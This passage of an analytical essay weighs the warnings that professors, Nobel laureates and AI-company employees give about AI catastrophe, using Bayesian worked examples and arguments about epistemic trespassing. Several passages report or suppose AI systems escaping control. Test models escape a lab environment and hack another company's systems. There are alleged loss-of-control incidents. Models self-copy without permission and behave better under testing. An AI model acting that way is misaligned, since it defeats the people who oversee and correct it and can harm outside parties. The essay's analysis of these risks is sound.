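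*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), published in Science six weeks later, took the same approach. It had 20 authors, the original 17 plus Chayes, Cuéllar and Scott Singer of Carnegie. Yejin Choi had since moved to Stanford and Emma Pierson to Berkeley, so half of the 20 were now faculty at the two universities.

Its subtitle asks for policy that is informed by evidence and also helps to generate it. Where experts disagree about a kind of risk, the 20 authors want governments to respond by speeding up research. In 2024 most of the same people had stressed how much evidence a strong law would need, though they had also mentioned transparency rules and incident reports. The change is more one of emphasis than a reversal, but it makes their position harder to use as an excuse for delay.

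Stanford HAI's *Top scholars call for evidence based approach to AI policy* adds that governments can help scientists reach a consensus, including on what they don't know. That would be useful, but Jordan and Russell have worked at the same university for decades and still disagree about the danger, so a government that waited for consensus on it could wait a very long time.

### When the first failure can't be undone

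The most serious objection to asking for evidence first is that some disasters leave no chance to respond afterward. Regulators can withdraw a faulty medical device after it kills several patients and so protect the others, but if an AI system caused human extinction, nobody would be left to act on the evidence.

How much evidence a government needs therefore depends on how much a mistake would cost. Suppose a rule costing $10 billion would certainly prevent a particular disaster. If the disaster would cost $50 billion, the rule is worth having only if the chance of the disaster is above 20 per cent. If it would cost $10 trillion, a chance above 0.1 per cent is enough. In 2024, Bommasani and his colleagues tied their standard of evidence to how drastic the policy was, but they didn't say that the standard should fall as the possible harm grows.

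But the same arithmetic shows why they also wanted evidence about remedies. If the $10 billion rule had only one chance in ten of preventing the $10 trillion disaster, the chance of disaster would have to be above 1 per cent, not 0.1, for the rule to be worth having. This is a significant concession to Russell's critics, because he admitted in his Senate testimony that nobody knew how to write a rule banning only the systems that threaten humanity's existence.

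Bommasani and colleagues partly answered the objection in their 2024 paper. They wanted an early warning system set up as soon as possible, to give society time to respond before anything devastating happened. They also proposed a blueprint matching possible discoveries with responses. For instance, governments might agree now that if a laboratory test shows a model can copy itself to other computers without permission, its developer must stop work on it until it is secure. People could agree on that response even if they disagreed about how likely such a result was.

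This answers the objection for dangers that show up in testing before they do damage. It works less well if an ability appears suddenly, if the testers look for the wrong thing, or if a model behaves better in tests than elsewhere. A blueprint also has no effect until a government commits to following it. The 2024 plan made the blueprint the last of four milestones, after a classification of risks, research on marginal risk and a classification of policies, and gave no dates for any of them.

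Gathering evidence takes time, which is a problem even when the harm is reversible. *International AI Safety Report 2026 capabilities outpacing safeguards*, a summary of a report to which over 30 countries contributed, describes an "evidence dilemma", in which the evidence about AI's risks is growing but is often out of date by the time anyone has collected and processed it. Wooldridge's AI100 panel similarly warned readers that its own report would be out of date by the time they read it.

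### Professors who fit neither camp

Dawn Song signed the extinction statement in May 2023, co-wrote Bengio's paper in Science a year later, and co-wrote the evidence paper four months after that. She is the only one of the ten Berkeley and Stanford faculty on that paper's 2025 version who also signed the extinction statement.

Song's signature is easy to reconcile with the evidence paper, since a person can think extinction deserves urgent attention and still not know which law would prevent it. The evidence paper is harder to reconcile with the paper she wrote with Bengio, which puts the burden of proof on developers to show that their most powerful systems are safe. The evidence paper instead treats a lack of evidence as a reason against drastic laws. Song could consistently support both if she wanted the burden to move to the company once tests had found a dangerous ability. She may also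 have compromised on the wording, since she had 24 co-authors on one paper and 16 on the other.

The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan co-wrote both evidence papers with Song, although his view of AI is very different from hers. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, he and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject treating it as something like a separate species. He and Song could agree on a research programme because it would be useful whichever of them was right about superintelligence.

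Li and Liang are also hard to classify as believers or sceptics. Li ranks present harms above extinction, yet she led a group that told a governor to prepare for harms that might be irreversible. Liang accepted Open Philanthropy funding for safety research and worked on both evidence papers and the California report, but he isn't among the extinction statement's signatories.

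## How much evidence a professor's endorsement provides

The faculty who asked for evidence before policy mostly meant test results, incident reports and measurements of risk. Most people will never read these and rely instead on what others tell them, which philosophers call testimony. A professor's testimony about AI catastrophe should count for more than a stranger's only if the professor is in a better position to know.

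### Whether AI researchers are the right experts

The chemist Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes and later told the public that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested the idea and found no such effect. Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, treats Pauling as a warning about experts who judge questions outside their own fields. He defines an expert, famous or not, as someone with enough evidence to answer a field's questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence well.

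Some questions require evidence or skills from several fields. Ballantyne calls them hybridized questions, and one of his examples is what killed the dinosaurs, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. Whether AI will cause human extinction is also a hybridized question. Computer scientists can say what a system with a badly specified objective tends to do. But economists may know more about whether companies would deploy it anyway, political scientists about whether governments would react in time, and biologists about whether an engineered virus could kill everyone.

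Ballantyne advises experts who face such a question either to learn the other fields or to give confident answers only to the part within their own field. They can also make conditional claims, such as "if another field shows this, then that follows". Much of Russell's 2014 argument is conditional in this way, since it describes what would often happen if somebody gave a very capable machine a badly specified objective. Russell is as qualified as anyone to make that claim, but he is less qualified to say that companies will build the machine or that nobody will manage to stop it.

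Ballantyne doubts that trespassers can rely on good reasoning to work in every field, because psychologists find that skills often fail to carry over to unfamiliar problems, or carry over when they shouldn't. In one study, researchers told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. About three quarters gave a number. An AI researcher risks a similar mistake by treating world politics as another optimisation problem, or by assuming that a superintelligent machine will be as easy to correct as a faulty program.

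In a 2021 survey of sceptics, which he wrote alone, Yampolskiy also distinguishes expertise in AI from expertise in AI safety. He points out that somebody who knows all about cement doesn't necessarily know where to put a building's emergency exits. Field's survey gives this some support. Among participants who knew the term "scalable oversight", which refers to supervising machines more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the other participants.

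However, people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary of AI safety. If only safety researchers count as experts, a poll of experts will mostly reach people who thought the danger serious enough to make it their career. Astrologers know more about astrology than anyone else, but their agreement wouldn't show that it works. Yampolskiy, who according to Field puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, also has a stake in a definition that excludes most of his critics.

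Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy apply Ballantyne's argument unevenly. They use it against the idea that the opinions of working computer scientists and engineers are the ones that matter. But they answer the objection that many safety researchers don't write code by saying that nobody has to work in a laboratory to understand the danger of a pandemic. If that is a good answer, an AI researcher who has never published on safety can give it too.

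Russell has worked on AI for decades and published on how to control it. A physicist or a doctor who signed the extinction statement may have no expertise in either subject.

One reply is that no field is better placed, as Karnofsky concluded. *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, asks who gets to assign ownership of a question to particular experts. Ballantyne himself suspects that people have to trespass to answer most important questions. This is a good defence of Russell's right to speak, but it doesn't make him more reliable. If nobody has enough evidence, then everyone, including the sceptics, should be less confident.

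Ballantyne's remedy is to work with people from the other fields, who can say whether an answer sounds right. Russell's co-authors on the 2024 Science paper on extreme risks included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, so it was something like the collaboration Ballantyne recommends. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley are more lenient than Ballantyne about when trespassers have the skills and evidence they need, but they too insist that a trespasser must know whose opinions to take seriously.

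Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, quotes the philosopher Mikkel Gerken's guideline that experts speaking outside their field should qualify what they say if listeners might take it for expert testimony. Russell did this in the Senate when he told Marsha Blackburn that he was no expert on copyright. An expert who signs a single sentence about extinction has no room to add such a qualification.

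### A worked example

Someone who can't judge the technical argument can still look for clues about whom to believe. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five: each expert's arguments, credentials, interests, and track record, and how many other experts agree.

Several of Goldman's clues are little help in choosing between Russell and Jordan. Both have outstanding credentials, and nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction. Goldman also suggests watching whether one expert keeps answering the other's points while his own go unanswered. But he warns that a quick, smooth reply may only show practice in debating, and Russell has been answering the same objections for years. The remaining clue is the number of experts who agree, which open letters provide.

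Suppose a member of the public thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the concern about AI catastrophe is sound, meaning that the danger is big enough to deserve a serious effort to prevent it. Suppose also that a professor who considers the matter will endorse the concern with probability 0.3 if it is sound and 0.1 if it isn't. These numbers are invented, and the 0.3 is low because many professors who agree with a cause never say so publicly.

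If 100 of 1,000 concerns like this one were sound, the professor would endorse 30 of the sound ones and 90 of the other 900. So 30 of the 120 endorsed concerns would be sound, and one endorsement would raise the probability that a concern is sound from 10 to 25 per cent.

The calculation is quicker with odds. A probability of 10 per cent is odds of 1 to 9. An endorsement is three times as likely if the concern is sound as if it is not (0.3 ÷ 0.1 = 3), so it multiplies the odds by 3, giving 3 to 9, or 25 per cent. Endorsements from five professors who decide independently multiply the odds by 3 five times, or by 243. The odds become 243 to 9, or 27 to 1, which is a probability of about 96 per cent.

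If four of the five just repeat what the first one says, the probability stays at 25 per cent. Goldman compares such people to a guru's blind followers, who would agree with him whether he was right or wrong. He shows that their agreement adds no evidence even if they follow their leader only some of the time. If a colleague would back Russell with probability 0.8 whether or not the concern is sound, the colleague's support leaves the odds unchanged. If that probability fell to 0.6 when the concern was unsound, because the colleague would sometimes catch a mistake, the support would multiply the odds by 1.33 and raise the 25 per cent to about 31 per cent.

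So a professor's endorsement can be evidence even if they didn't reach their view in isolation. Judea Pearl heard the argument from Russell, but he read a whole book of it and could have found a flaw, so his agreement adds some evidence. In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's principle about followers isn't true in general. One reason to doubt it is that people choose whom to follow. If a student with good judgement listened to several professors before joining Russell's centre, the student is more likely to have picked someone who is right.

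The five Berkeley endorsements are only partly independent, because Dragan wrote papers with Russell, and Song and Steinhardt had supervised the organiser of the statement they signed. The same is true of the sceptics' opinions, since Ng was Jordan's student.

How much evidence a signature provides also depends on the wording of the statement. A professor might sign a mild text like the 2015 research letter with probability 0.6 if the concern is sound and 0.5 if it isn't. Each signature then multiplies the odds that the concern is sound by only 1.2, and five independent signatures raise its probability from 10 per cent to about 22 per cent. Two signatures on a blunt statement may be stronger evidence than many on one that nearly anyone could accept.

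An endorsement also provides less evidence to someone who has already checked the reasoning. In his essay *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Yudkowsky imagines a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. Without other information, it makes sense to believe the geologist. If both gave their full reasons and the listener could follow them, the speaker's identity would matter much less. A reader who finds "Of Myths and Moonshine" convincing, and becomes more convinced on noticing that a Berkeley professor wrote it, may be counting the same evidence twice. Russell's standing should add the most evidence where readers can't check his reasoning, such as on how capable future systems could become.

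### What the silent professors think

So far the example has ignored the professors who didn't sign. Suppose five of a department's 30 professors independently endorse the concern and 25 don't. If those 25 considered it and declined, their refusals are evidence too. A professor declines with probability 0.7 if the concern is sound and 0.9 if it isn't, so each refusal multiplies the odds by 0.78, and all 25 together multiply them by about 0.002. This more than cancels the five endorsements, and the probability drops to about 5 per cent, half its starting value.

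The result makes sense because, with these numbers, we would expect about nine endorsements from the department if the concern is sound and about three if it isn't, and five is closer to three.

| What the 30 professors did | Probability that the concern is sound |
|---|---|
| 5 endorsed it independently; 25 never considered it | 96% |
| 5 endorsed it independently; 10 considered it and declined; 15 never considered it | 69% |
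| 5 endorsed it independently; 25 considered it and declined | 5% |
| 5 endorsed it but only repeated one another; 25 never considered it | 25% |

The same five signatures can therefore be strong evidence for the concern or weak evidence against it, depending on what the other professors were thinking, so reporting only the signatures leaves out most of what a reader needs to know.

Professors who stay silent have seldom considered the argument and rejected it. Many AI researchers haven't encountered it. In Field's survey, 70 per cent of the academics had at most heard of instrumental convergence, and 30 per cent had at most heard of the alignment problem. Others never saw the invitation to sign a public statement, don't sign such statements, or disliked the wording. Abbeel and Darrell didn't sign the extinction statement but later co-wrote a paper warning of the same danger.

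Some professors may also have kept quiet for fear of the consequences. Yampolskiy reports that after a paper described how someone might deliberately build a malevolent AI, senior researchers contacted the people who wrote it, worried about its effect on research funding. A professor with that worry might stay silent because the concern seemed all too plausible.

Silence can still be evidence, because a Berkeley computer scientist whose colleague runs a centre devoted to the problem has probably thought about it more than Field's typical respondent has. Jordan, Recht, Goldberg and Gopnik also publicly rejected the concern. Suppose a public rejection is as informative as an endorsement, so that a professor makes one with probability 0.1 if the concern is sound and 0.3 if it isn't. Each rejection then cancels one endorsement, so five independent endorsements and four independent rejections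 leave the probability at 25 per cent, the same as after a single endorsement.

### Price's low bar

Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher, thinks it would be a serious mistake to set the subject aside until eminent professors agree, even if their views largely cancel out. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2024), he starts from the risk-management rule that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

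Following the philosopher Heather Douglas, Price uses hospitals and courts to illustrate the rule that the side whose mistake would do more harm has to prove more. Emergency doctors treat patients as possible heart attack cases even though many turn out to be fine, because missing a real heart attack could kill someone. Criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse. Wrongly dismissing a threat to humanity could kill eight billion people. Price concludes that people who raise the concern need only a modest case, while people who want to dismiss it need an extremely strong one.

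Price's main historical example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before, engineers at the company that supplied the seals in its booster rockets warned that cold weather made a launch too dangerous. NASA officials objected, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management was aiming for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Price thinks AI should meet at least the safety standard of commercial aviation, which he estimates at one serious accident in ten million flights.

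The comparison with the Challenger engineers is imperfect. As Price says, they had designed the part they were worried about, whereas no one has yet built the machines that worry Russell. People also remember the Challenger warning because it came true, so it can't show how often such warnings are false. And a rate per flight is hard to apply as a standard for something that humanity may do only once.

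Even so, the argument limits how much reassurance a sceptical professor can provide. Suppose Jordan says there is no danger, and that on questions like this he is right 99 per cent of the time. Somebody who had put the chance of danger at 10 per cent should then lower it to about 0.11 per cent, or one in 900. That is much lower, but still over 10,000 times the aviation figure. If Price has set the standard correctly, no professor's assurance could be enough to settle the question.

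*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a Noema essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, calls extinction by a rogue AI "an extremely unlikely scenario". The three include senior AI researchers, and they give proper reasons for their view. They argue that a superintelligent machine would run into physical limits, and that researchers would have several chances to intervene before it escaped control. But "extremely unlikely" could mean one in 1,000 or one in a billion, and on Price's view only a probability close to one in a billion would justify setting the subject aside. It is hard to see how anyone could honestly establish such a figure for a technology that doesn't exist yet.

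### Whether a low bar lets everything in

The obvious objection is that if a big enough disaster makes even a tiny probability important, anyone can demand attention by describing a bigger disaster. For example, a stranger could threaten to destroy the world by magic unless you handed over your wallet. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging.

Price replies that any sensible use of his rule must take into account the expertise of the people raising the alarm. He adds that the objection hardly applies to AI, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny.

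Price's point about probabilities is weak by itself, since a mugger can claim a high probability as easily as a low one. An estimate's weight depends on whether the people giving it have any way of knowing. He cites a 2021 survey of people who already worked on long-term AI risk and so were unlikely to call it negligible. The median estimate of 5 per cent among machine learning authors would have supported his point better.

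The appeal to expertise is stronger, but one professor's endorsement is a weak filter. Suppose 1,000 dire claims are in circulation and only one is sound. With the numbers used above, a professor who considered them all would endorse about 100 of the unsound ones, and any claim the professor endorsed would have roughly a 0.3 per cent chance of being sound. That is still far above Price's bar, but no government could properly investigate a hundred such claims, so it would have to rank them.

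AI catastrophe would rank high for reasons that don't depend on Russell's eminence. Companies are spending enormous sums to build such machines, and the argument describes a mechanism that other researchers can examine and test. The mugger's claim has no comparable support. So Price's rule doesn't have to justify every dire claim, but it must be combined with evidence about the claim itself.

How much evidence we need before taking a risk seriously also depends on what taking it seriously involves. *Democratising Risk*, by Cremer and Kemp, argues that basing decisions about existential risk on expected value is hard to justify when so much is uncertain. It also warns of "response risk", the risk that measures against a threat will themselves do harm. Price's low bar makes most sense for small, reversible steps such as reading the argument or paying researchers to look for flaws in it. Meeting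 that bar doesn't show that governments should halt an industry, because halting one by mistake could also do great harm.

Price was responding to a June 2023 editorial in Nature that told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday and called such talk fearmongering. He answered that the people raising the concern weren't fringe figures, and pointed out that Russell had given the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2021. The lectures are poor evidence that Russell is right, since they mainly show that the BBC thought he was worth hearing. But Price's argument only requires Russell to be credible enough that dismissing him without an argument would be reckless. Price isn't neutral, since he was once academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose advisory board included Russell.

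### A serious question and a true claim

In the worked example, "sound" meant that the danger deserves a serious effort to prevent it. The 96 per cent was the probability of that, not the probability that AI will wipe people out. Five professors who each put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent could all honestly endorse the concern. Somebody who trusted them completely would also put the chance at 5 per cent, and would think it well worth trying to reduce.

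Professors are much better judges of whether a question deserves study than of whether AI will end in catastrophe. Every year they decide which problems students should work on and which proposals to fund, so they have practice in telling whether a question is clear enough to study and whether someone has already answered it. Ballantyne similarly allows that trespassers can reasonably investigate a question outside their field even when they shouldn't be confident about the answer. Field's respondents seem to have made this distinction, since many thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks but also thought those risks were overstated.

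Endorsements can help give a question academic legitimacy, but the number of professors who sign a letter about a machine does not change how dangerous it is.

A serious question can also have a reassuring answer. In December 2004, astronomers calculated that the asteroid Apophis had as much as a 2.7 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2029. Within days they found it in older images, which let them calculate its orbit more precisely and rule out the collision. An astronomer who had said in the meantime that Apophis needed urgent attention would have been right, even though it was not going to hit.

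## When prize winners and company employees gave the same warning

In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent the methods behind today's AI systems, began to give much the same warning as Russell. In 2026 over a thousand employees of AI companies signed a letter about losing control of AI, and a young researcher's resignation from Anthropic became world news. Hinton and Bengio's scientific fame and the employees' inside knowledge gave them kinds of authority that Russell lacked.

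### Hinton and Bengio

Hinton left Google in May 2023, aged 75, after working there part time for a decade. He said he wanted to talk about AI's dangers without considering the effect on Google, though he thought the company had acted responsibly. He told the New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or more, but no longer did.

Hinton had a technical reason for concern that was not part of Russell's argument. A large language model had perhaps a trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in a human brain, yet it held far more knowledge than any one person. Its way of learning might therefore be better than the brain's. Copies of a model can also pool what they learn by exchanging the numbers that store it. If 1,000 copies are each trained on 1,000 different books, every copy can benefit from all million books, whereas people have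 to teach one another slowly, by talking.

Hinton had spent some fifty years on neural networks and was better placed than Russell to make this comparison. His job at Google also gave him access to PaLM, a model that outsiders couldn't yet use, and he was struck that it could explain why a joke was funny. But his argument is mainly a reason to expect machines to overtake people soon. Whether they would then take control depends on their goals, and Russell had published much more about that.

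In October 2024 Hinton and the physicist John Hopfield won the Nobel Prize in Physics for their work on neural networks. The prize was for research from the 1980s, not forecasts, and it made Hinton more famous without adding to his knowledge of AI. Nobel laureates can also be wrong, as Linus Pauling was when he recommended vitamin C for cancer after winning two Nobels.

That December he told BBC radio that he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years at 10 to 20 per cent. He has also said that his own impression is above 50 per cent, but that he gives a lower figure because other people think the risk is smaller. Since his public estimate already includes some of his colleagues' doubts, averaging it with their estimates counts those doubts twice.

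Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal, so he differs from Russell more in fame than in position. When he and Russell testified to the Senate in July 2023, Bengio said that he and Hinton had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it could be a few years or decades away. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, reports that Bengio considers even a 1 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable. This is close to Huw Price's argument about low bars, which people without prizes can also make.

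Neither man had an obvious reason to invent the danger, since it implied that their life's work might end in disaster. Bengio does now have to raise money for LawZero, a nonprofit he launched with $30 million to build AI that has no goals of its own and can check other companies' systems. He also wants independent outsiders to examine how AI companies handle safety, because he can't do it himself, despite his fame.

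Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun, who rejects the warning. Someone who simply defers to prize winners would have to explain why the views of two of them should count for more than the view of the third.

### What professors cannot inspect

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a laboratory environment, reached the open internet and hacked another company's systems, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN report reprinted by ABC30. Companies build the leading systems, and professors normally can't examine them before release.

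Professors can still learn a lot from the models that companies sell. Dawn Song's group at Berkeley, for example, developed CyberGym, which tests whether AI agents can find flaws in real software. But professors usually get the models late, and they don't see the failed versions or hear what executives say about them.

Whether readers need inside information depends on the claim. Russell wrote his 2014 argument about badly specified objectives without seeing any secret system, and readers can check it the same way. But to learn how capable next year's models are, or how often test models misbehave, they need an account from someone inside the company or the company's permission to examine the models.

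Some companies have begun to give that permission. *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026) reported in November that outside evaluators were moving inside OpenAI as California sued the company over 80 alleged loss-of-control incidents. In *AI #195*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) called them "somewhat embedded evaluators".

### The employees' letter

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The letter says that these companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. The signatories, now 1,171, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

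They wanted governments and companies to be able to slow down later, but, as Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. ABC30 still reported in its headline that they were calling for a slowdown, much as some headlines in 2015 had exaggerated the research letter.

The signatories knew more than most professors about how close the companies were to automating research. They also had salaries and often shares to protect, but signing probably put few of them at risk. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the letter, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. Employees of Meta and Google had less assurance of their employers' support, since Meta declined to comment and Google didn't immediately respond. The request was also easy for a company to support, because a limit on every company would not make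 it fall behind its competitors.

Song and Anca Dragan both signed the 2023 extinction statement as Berkeley professors. The 2026 letter lists Song as a vice president for AI research at Meta and Dragan as a vice president for AI safety at Google, and neither entry mentions Berkeley. Treating the professors' warning and the employees' warning as independent would therefore count both women twice. Their new jobs also gave them better access to unreleased systems and a financial interest in their employers.

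### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI, and wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought their safety work was inadequate for the competitive pressure they were under, but Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that he didn't call it fake.

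Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, so he had seen how fast the models were improving. He was not an alignment researcher and had not been at Anthropic long. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) puts his time there at four months, while critics said six weeks.

Coxon wrote that executives choose their words to sound sensible in the press but "express fear privately". This was his most useful evidence, and it gives some support to Russell's belief that the heads of the leading companies secretly want to "disarm", though Coxon didn't say they wanted to stop.

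Other insiders then backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at over 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is strong evidence, because someone in his job would know if there were one. His job adds less weight to the 10 per cent figure, which is a personal estimate. Inside knowledge also did not settle whether Anthropic was behaving well. Hubinger thought it was trying its best. Chivers (2026) reports in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon said Anthropic was racing to get there first because it believed it was the only responsible laboratory.

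By paddo's figures, Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days, about 28 times as many as Jan Leike's 2024 announcement that he was leaving OpenAI over similar concerns. Paddo credits the difference to Coxon's colleagues, who confirmed what he said when they could have stayed silent. That is plausible, but other events could also explain some of the difference. OpenAI's test models had broken out only weeks earlier, and the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the thread appeared.

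### What the press called them

News stories usually introduced Russell as a textbook author, but they introduced the later speakers differently. The Information even passed judgment on Coxon in its headline, *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw*.

| Speaker | Description | Used by | Reason it gives to listen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | "The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI" | PC Gamer | He knows the subject |
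| Bengio | "AI godfather" | Quiroz-Gutierrez | He helped to create the technology |
| Signatories of the July letter | "AI insiders" | Stan | They have seen the systems |
| Coxon | "Anthropic Doomsayer" | The Information | He worked at Anthropic |

"Insider" is a very broad label that covers both Hubinger, who runs the relevant research, and a new employee who works on something else. "Godfather" has a similar weakness, because inventing a method doesn't make someone an expert on how governments will handle it.

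Coxon was also less careful than Russell, who had tried to keep the Terminator out of articles about AI. In CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, Coxon said AI's development "doesn't look that different" from the film.

### Whether the warnings are advertisements

Sceptics have long suspected AI companies of talking about the end of the world to make their products seem all-powerful. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, raises this suspicion and notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's share sale followed in November. Coxon denied that the fears he described were a "marketing stunt".

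His conduct lends him credibility. According to paddo, he left before any of his Anthropic shares had vested, and Stanciuc reports that he was leaving the industry altogether. He gained an enormous audience but gave up money to get it, which Russell never had to do. Hinton had also left his employer before he spoke freely.

A company that calls its product extremely powerful may attract investors, but admitting that it doesn't know how to control the product is more likely to attract regulators. Hubinger, who still worked for Anthropic, said both. The day after Coxon's posts, Senator Bernie Sanders cited "the very people building this technology" in support of a bill to pause AI development, though paddo says Sanders was already drafting it.

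The objection is stronger against executives. Amodei agreed with Coxon about the danger. But Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban might be necessary, while Amodei wrote in his essay that pacing AI "does not mean halting model training". Paddo thinks Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". If an executive would give the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning provides little evidence about it.

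### Whether the professors prepared the ground

Hinton and Bengio both knew the argument years before they acted on it. In the New Yorker's 2015 profile of Bostrom, Hinton said he didn't expect human-level AI before 2070, and admitted that he continued his research because "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". In 2019, Bengio praised *Human Compatible* and called its subject a fundamental challenge for humanity. But he didn't raise the alarm until 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, so Russell's standing and reasoning were presumably not enough to prompt him.

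The employees also pointed to the technology. The website for *Pacing the Frontier* opens with comments from a dozen signatories, and about half of them mention in their first lines how fast AI is improving. Matthew Rahtz of Google had spent three years measuring what models could do and still found the recent pace "a shock". The only scholar quoted in those lines is Melvin Kranzberg, a historian of technology. Nobody had asked the signatories who influenced them, so their silence about Russell is only weak evidence that he didn't, but the reasons they gave fit the view that they changed their minds because of the systems.

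New systems were still having this effect in November. Kahn (2026) wrote in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a report that AI was accelerating its own development had alarmed many people who work on AI.

LeCun saw the same progress as Hinton and Bengio and wasn't alarmed. To see a better language model as a threat, a researcher also needs some reason to think that people could lose control of it, and Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Russell had been supplying reasons for years. Hinton and Bengio spoke out in 2023 because of what the systems could do, and the older arguments help to explain why they warned of extinction as well as lost jobs.

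Russell's influence is easier to see in the careers of younger people. Micah Carroll, who studies misalignment at OpenAI and signed the July letter, did his doctorate at Berkeley under Dragan and Russell. Other insiders who gave the warning learned the argument from outsiders who had made it before Russell did. Hubinger, for example, came to Anthropic from MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute.

Professors had usually been the ones asked about the danger, as when GiveWell consulted one in 2014, but by November a professor was questioning a former company employee. *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026) describes an evening at Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, where the political scientist Rob Reich asked Coxon in front of about 200 people whether the world was "on the brink of an intelligence explosion".

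Coxon answered that question and also talked about nanotechnology and biological warfare, though his work in pretraining gave him no special authority on either. He told the audience that the companies "only give lip service to slowing down" so that their staff won't leave. His audience in September was large, but he said he still felt he was "shouting into the wind", and he hoped that popular figures could persuade more people to care.
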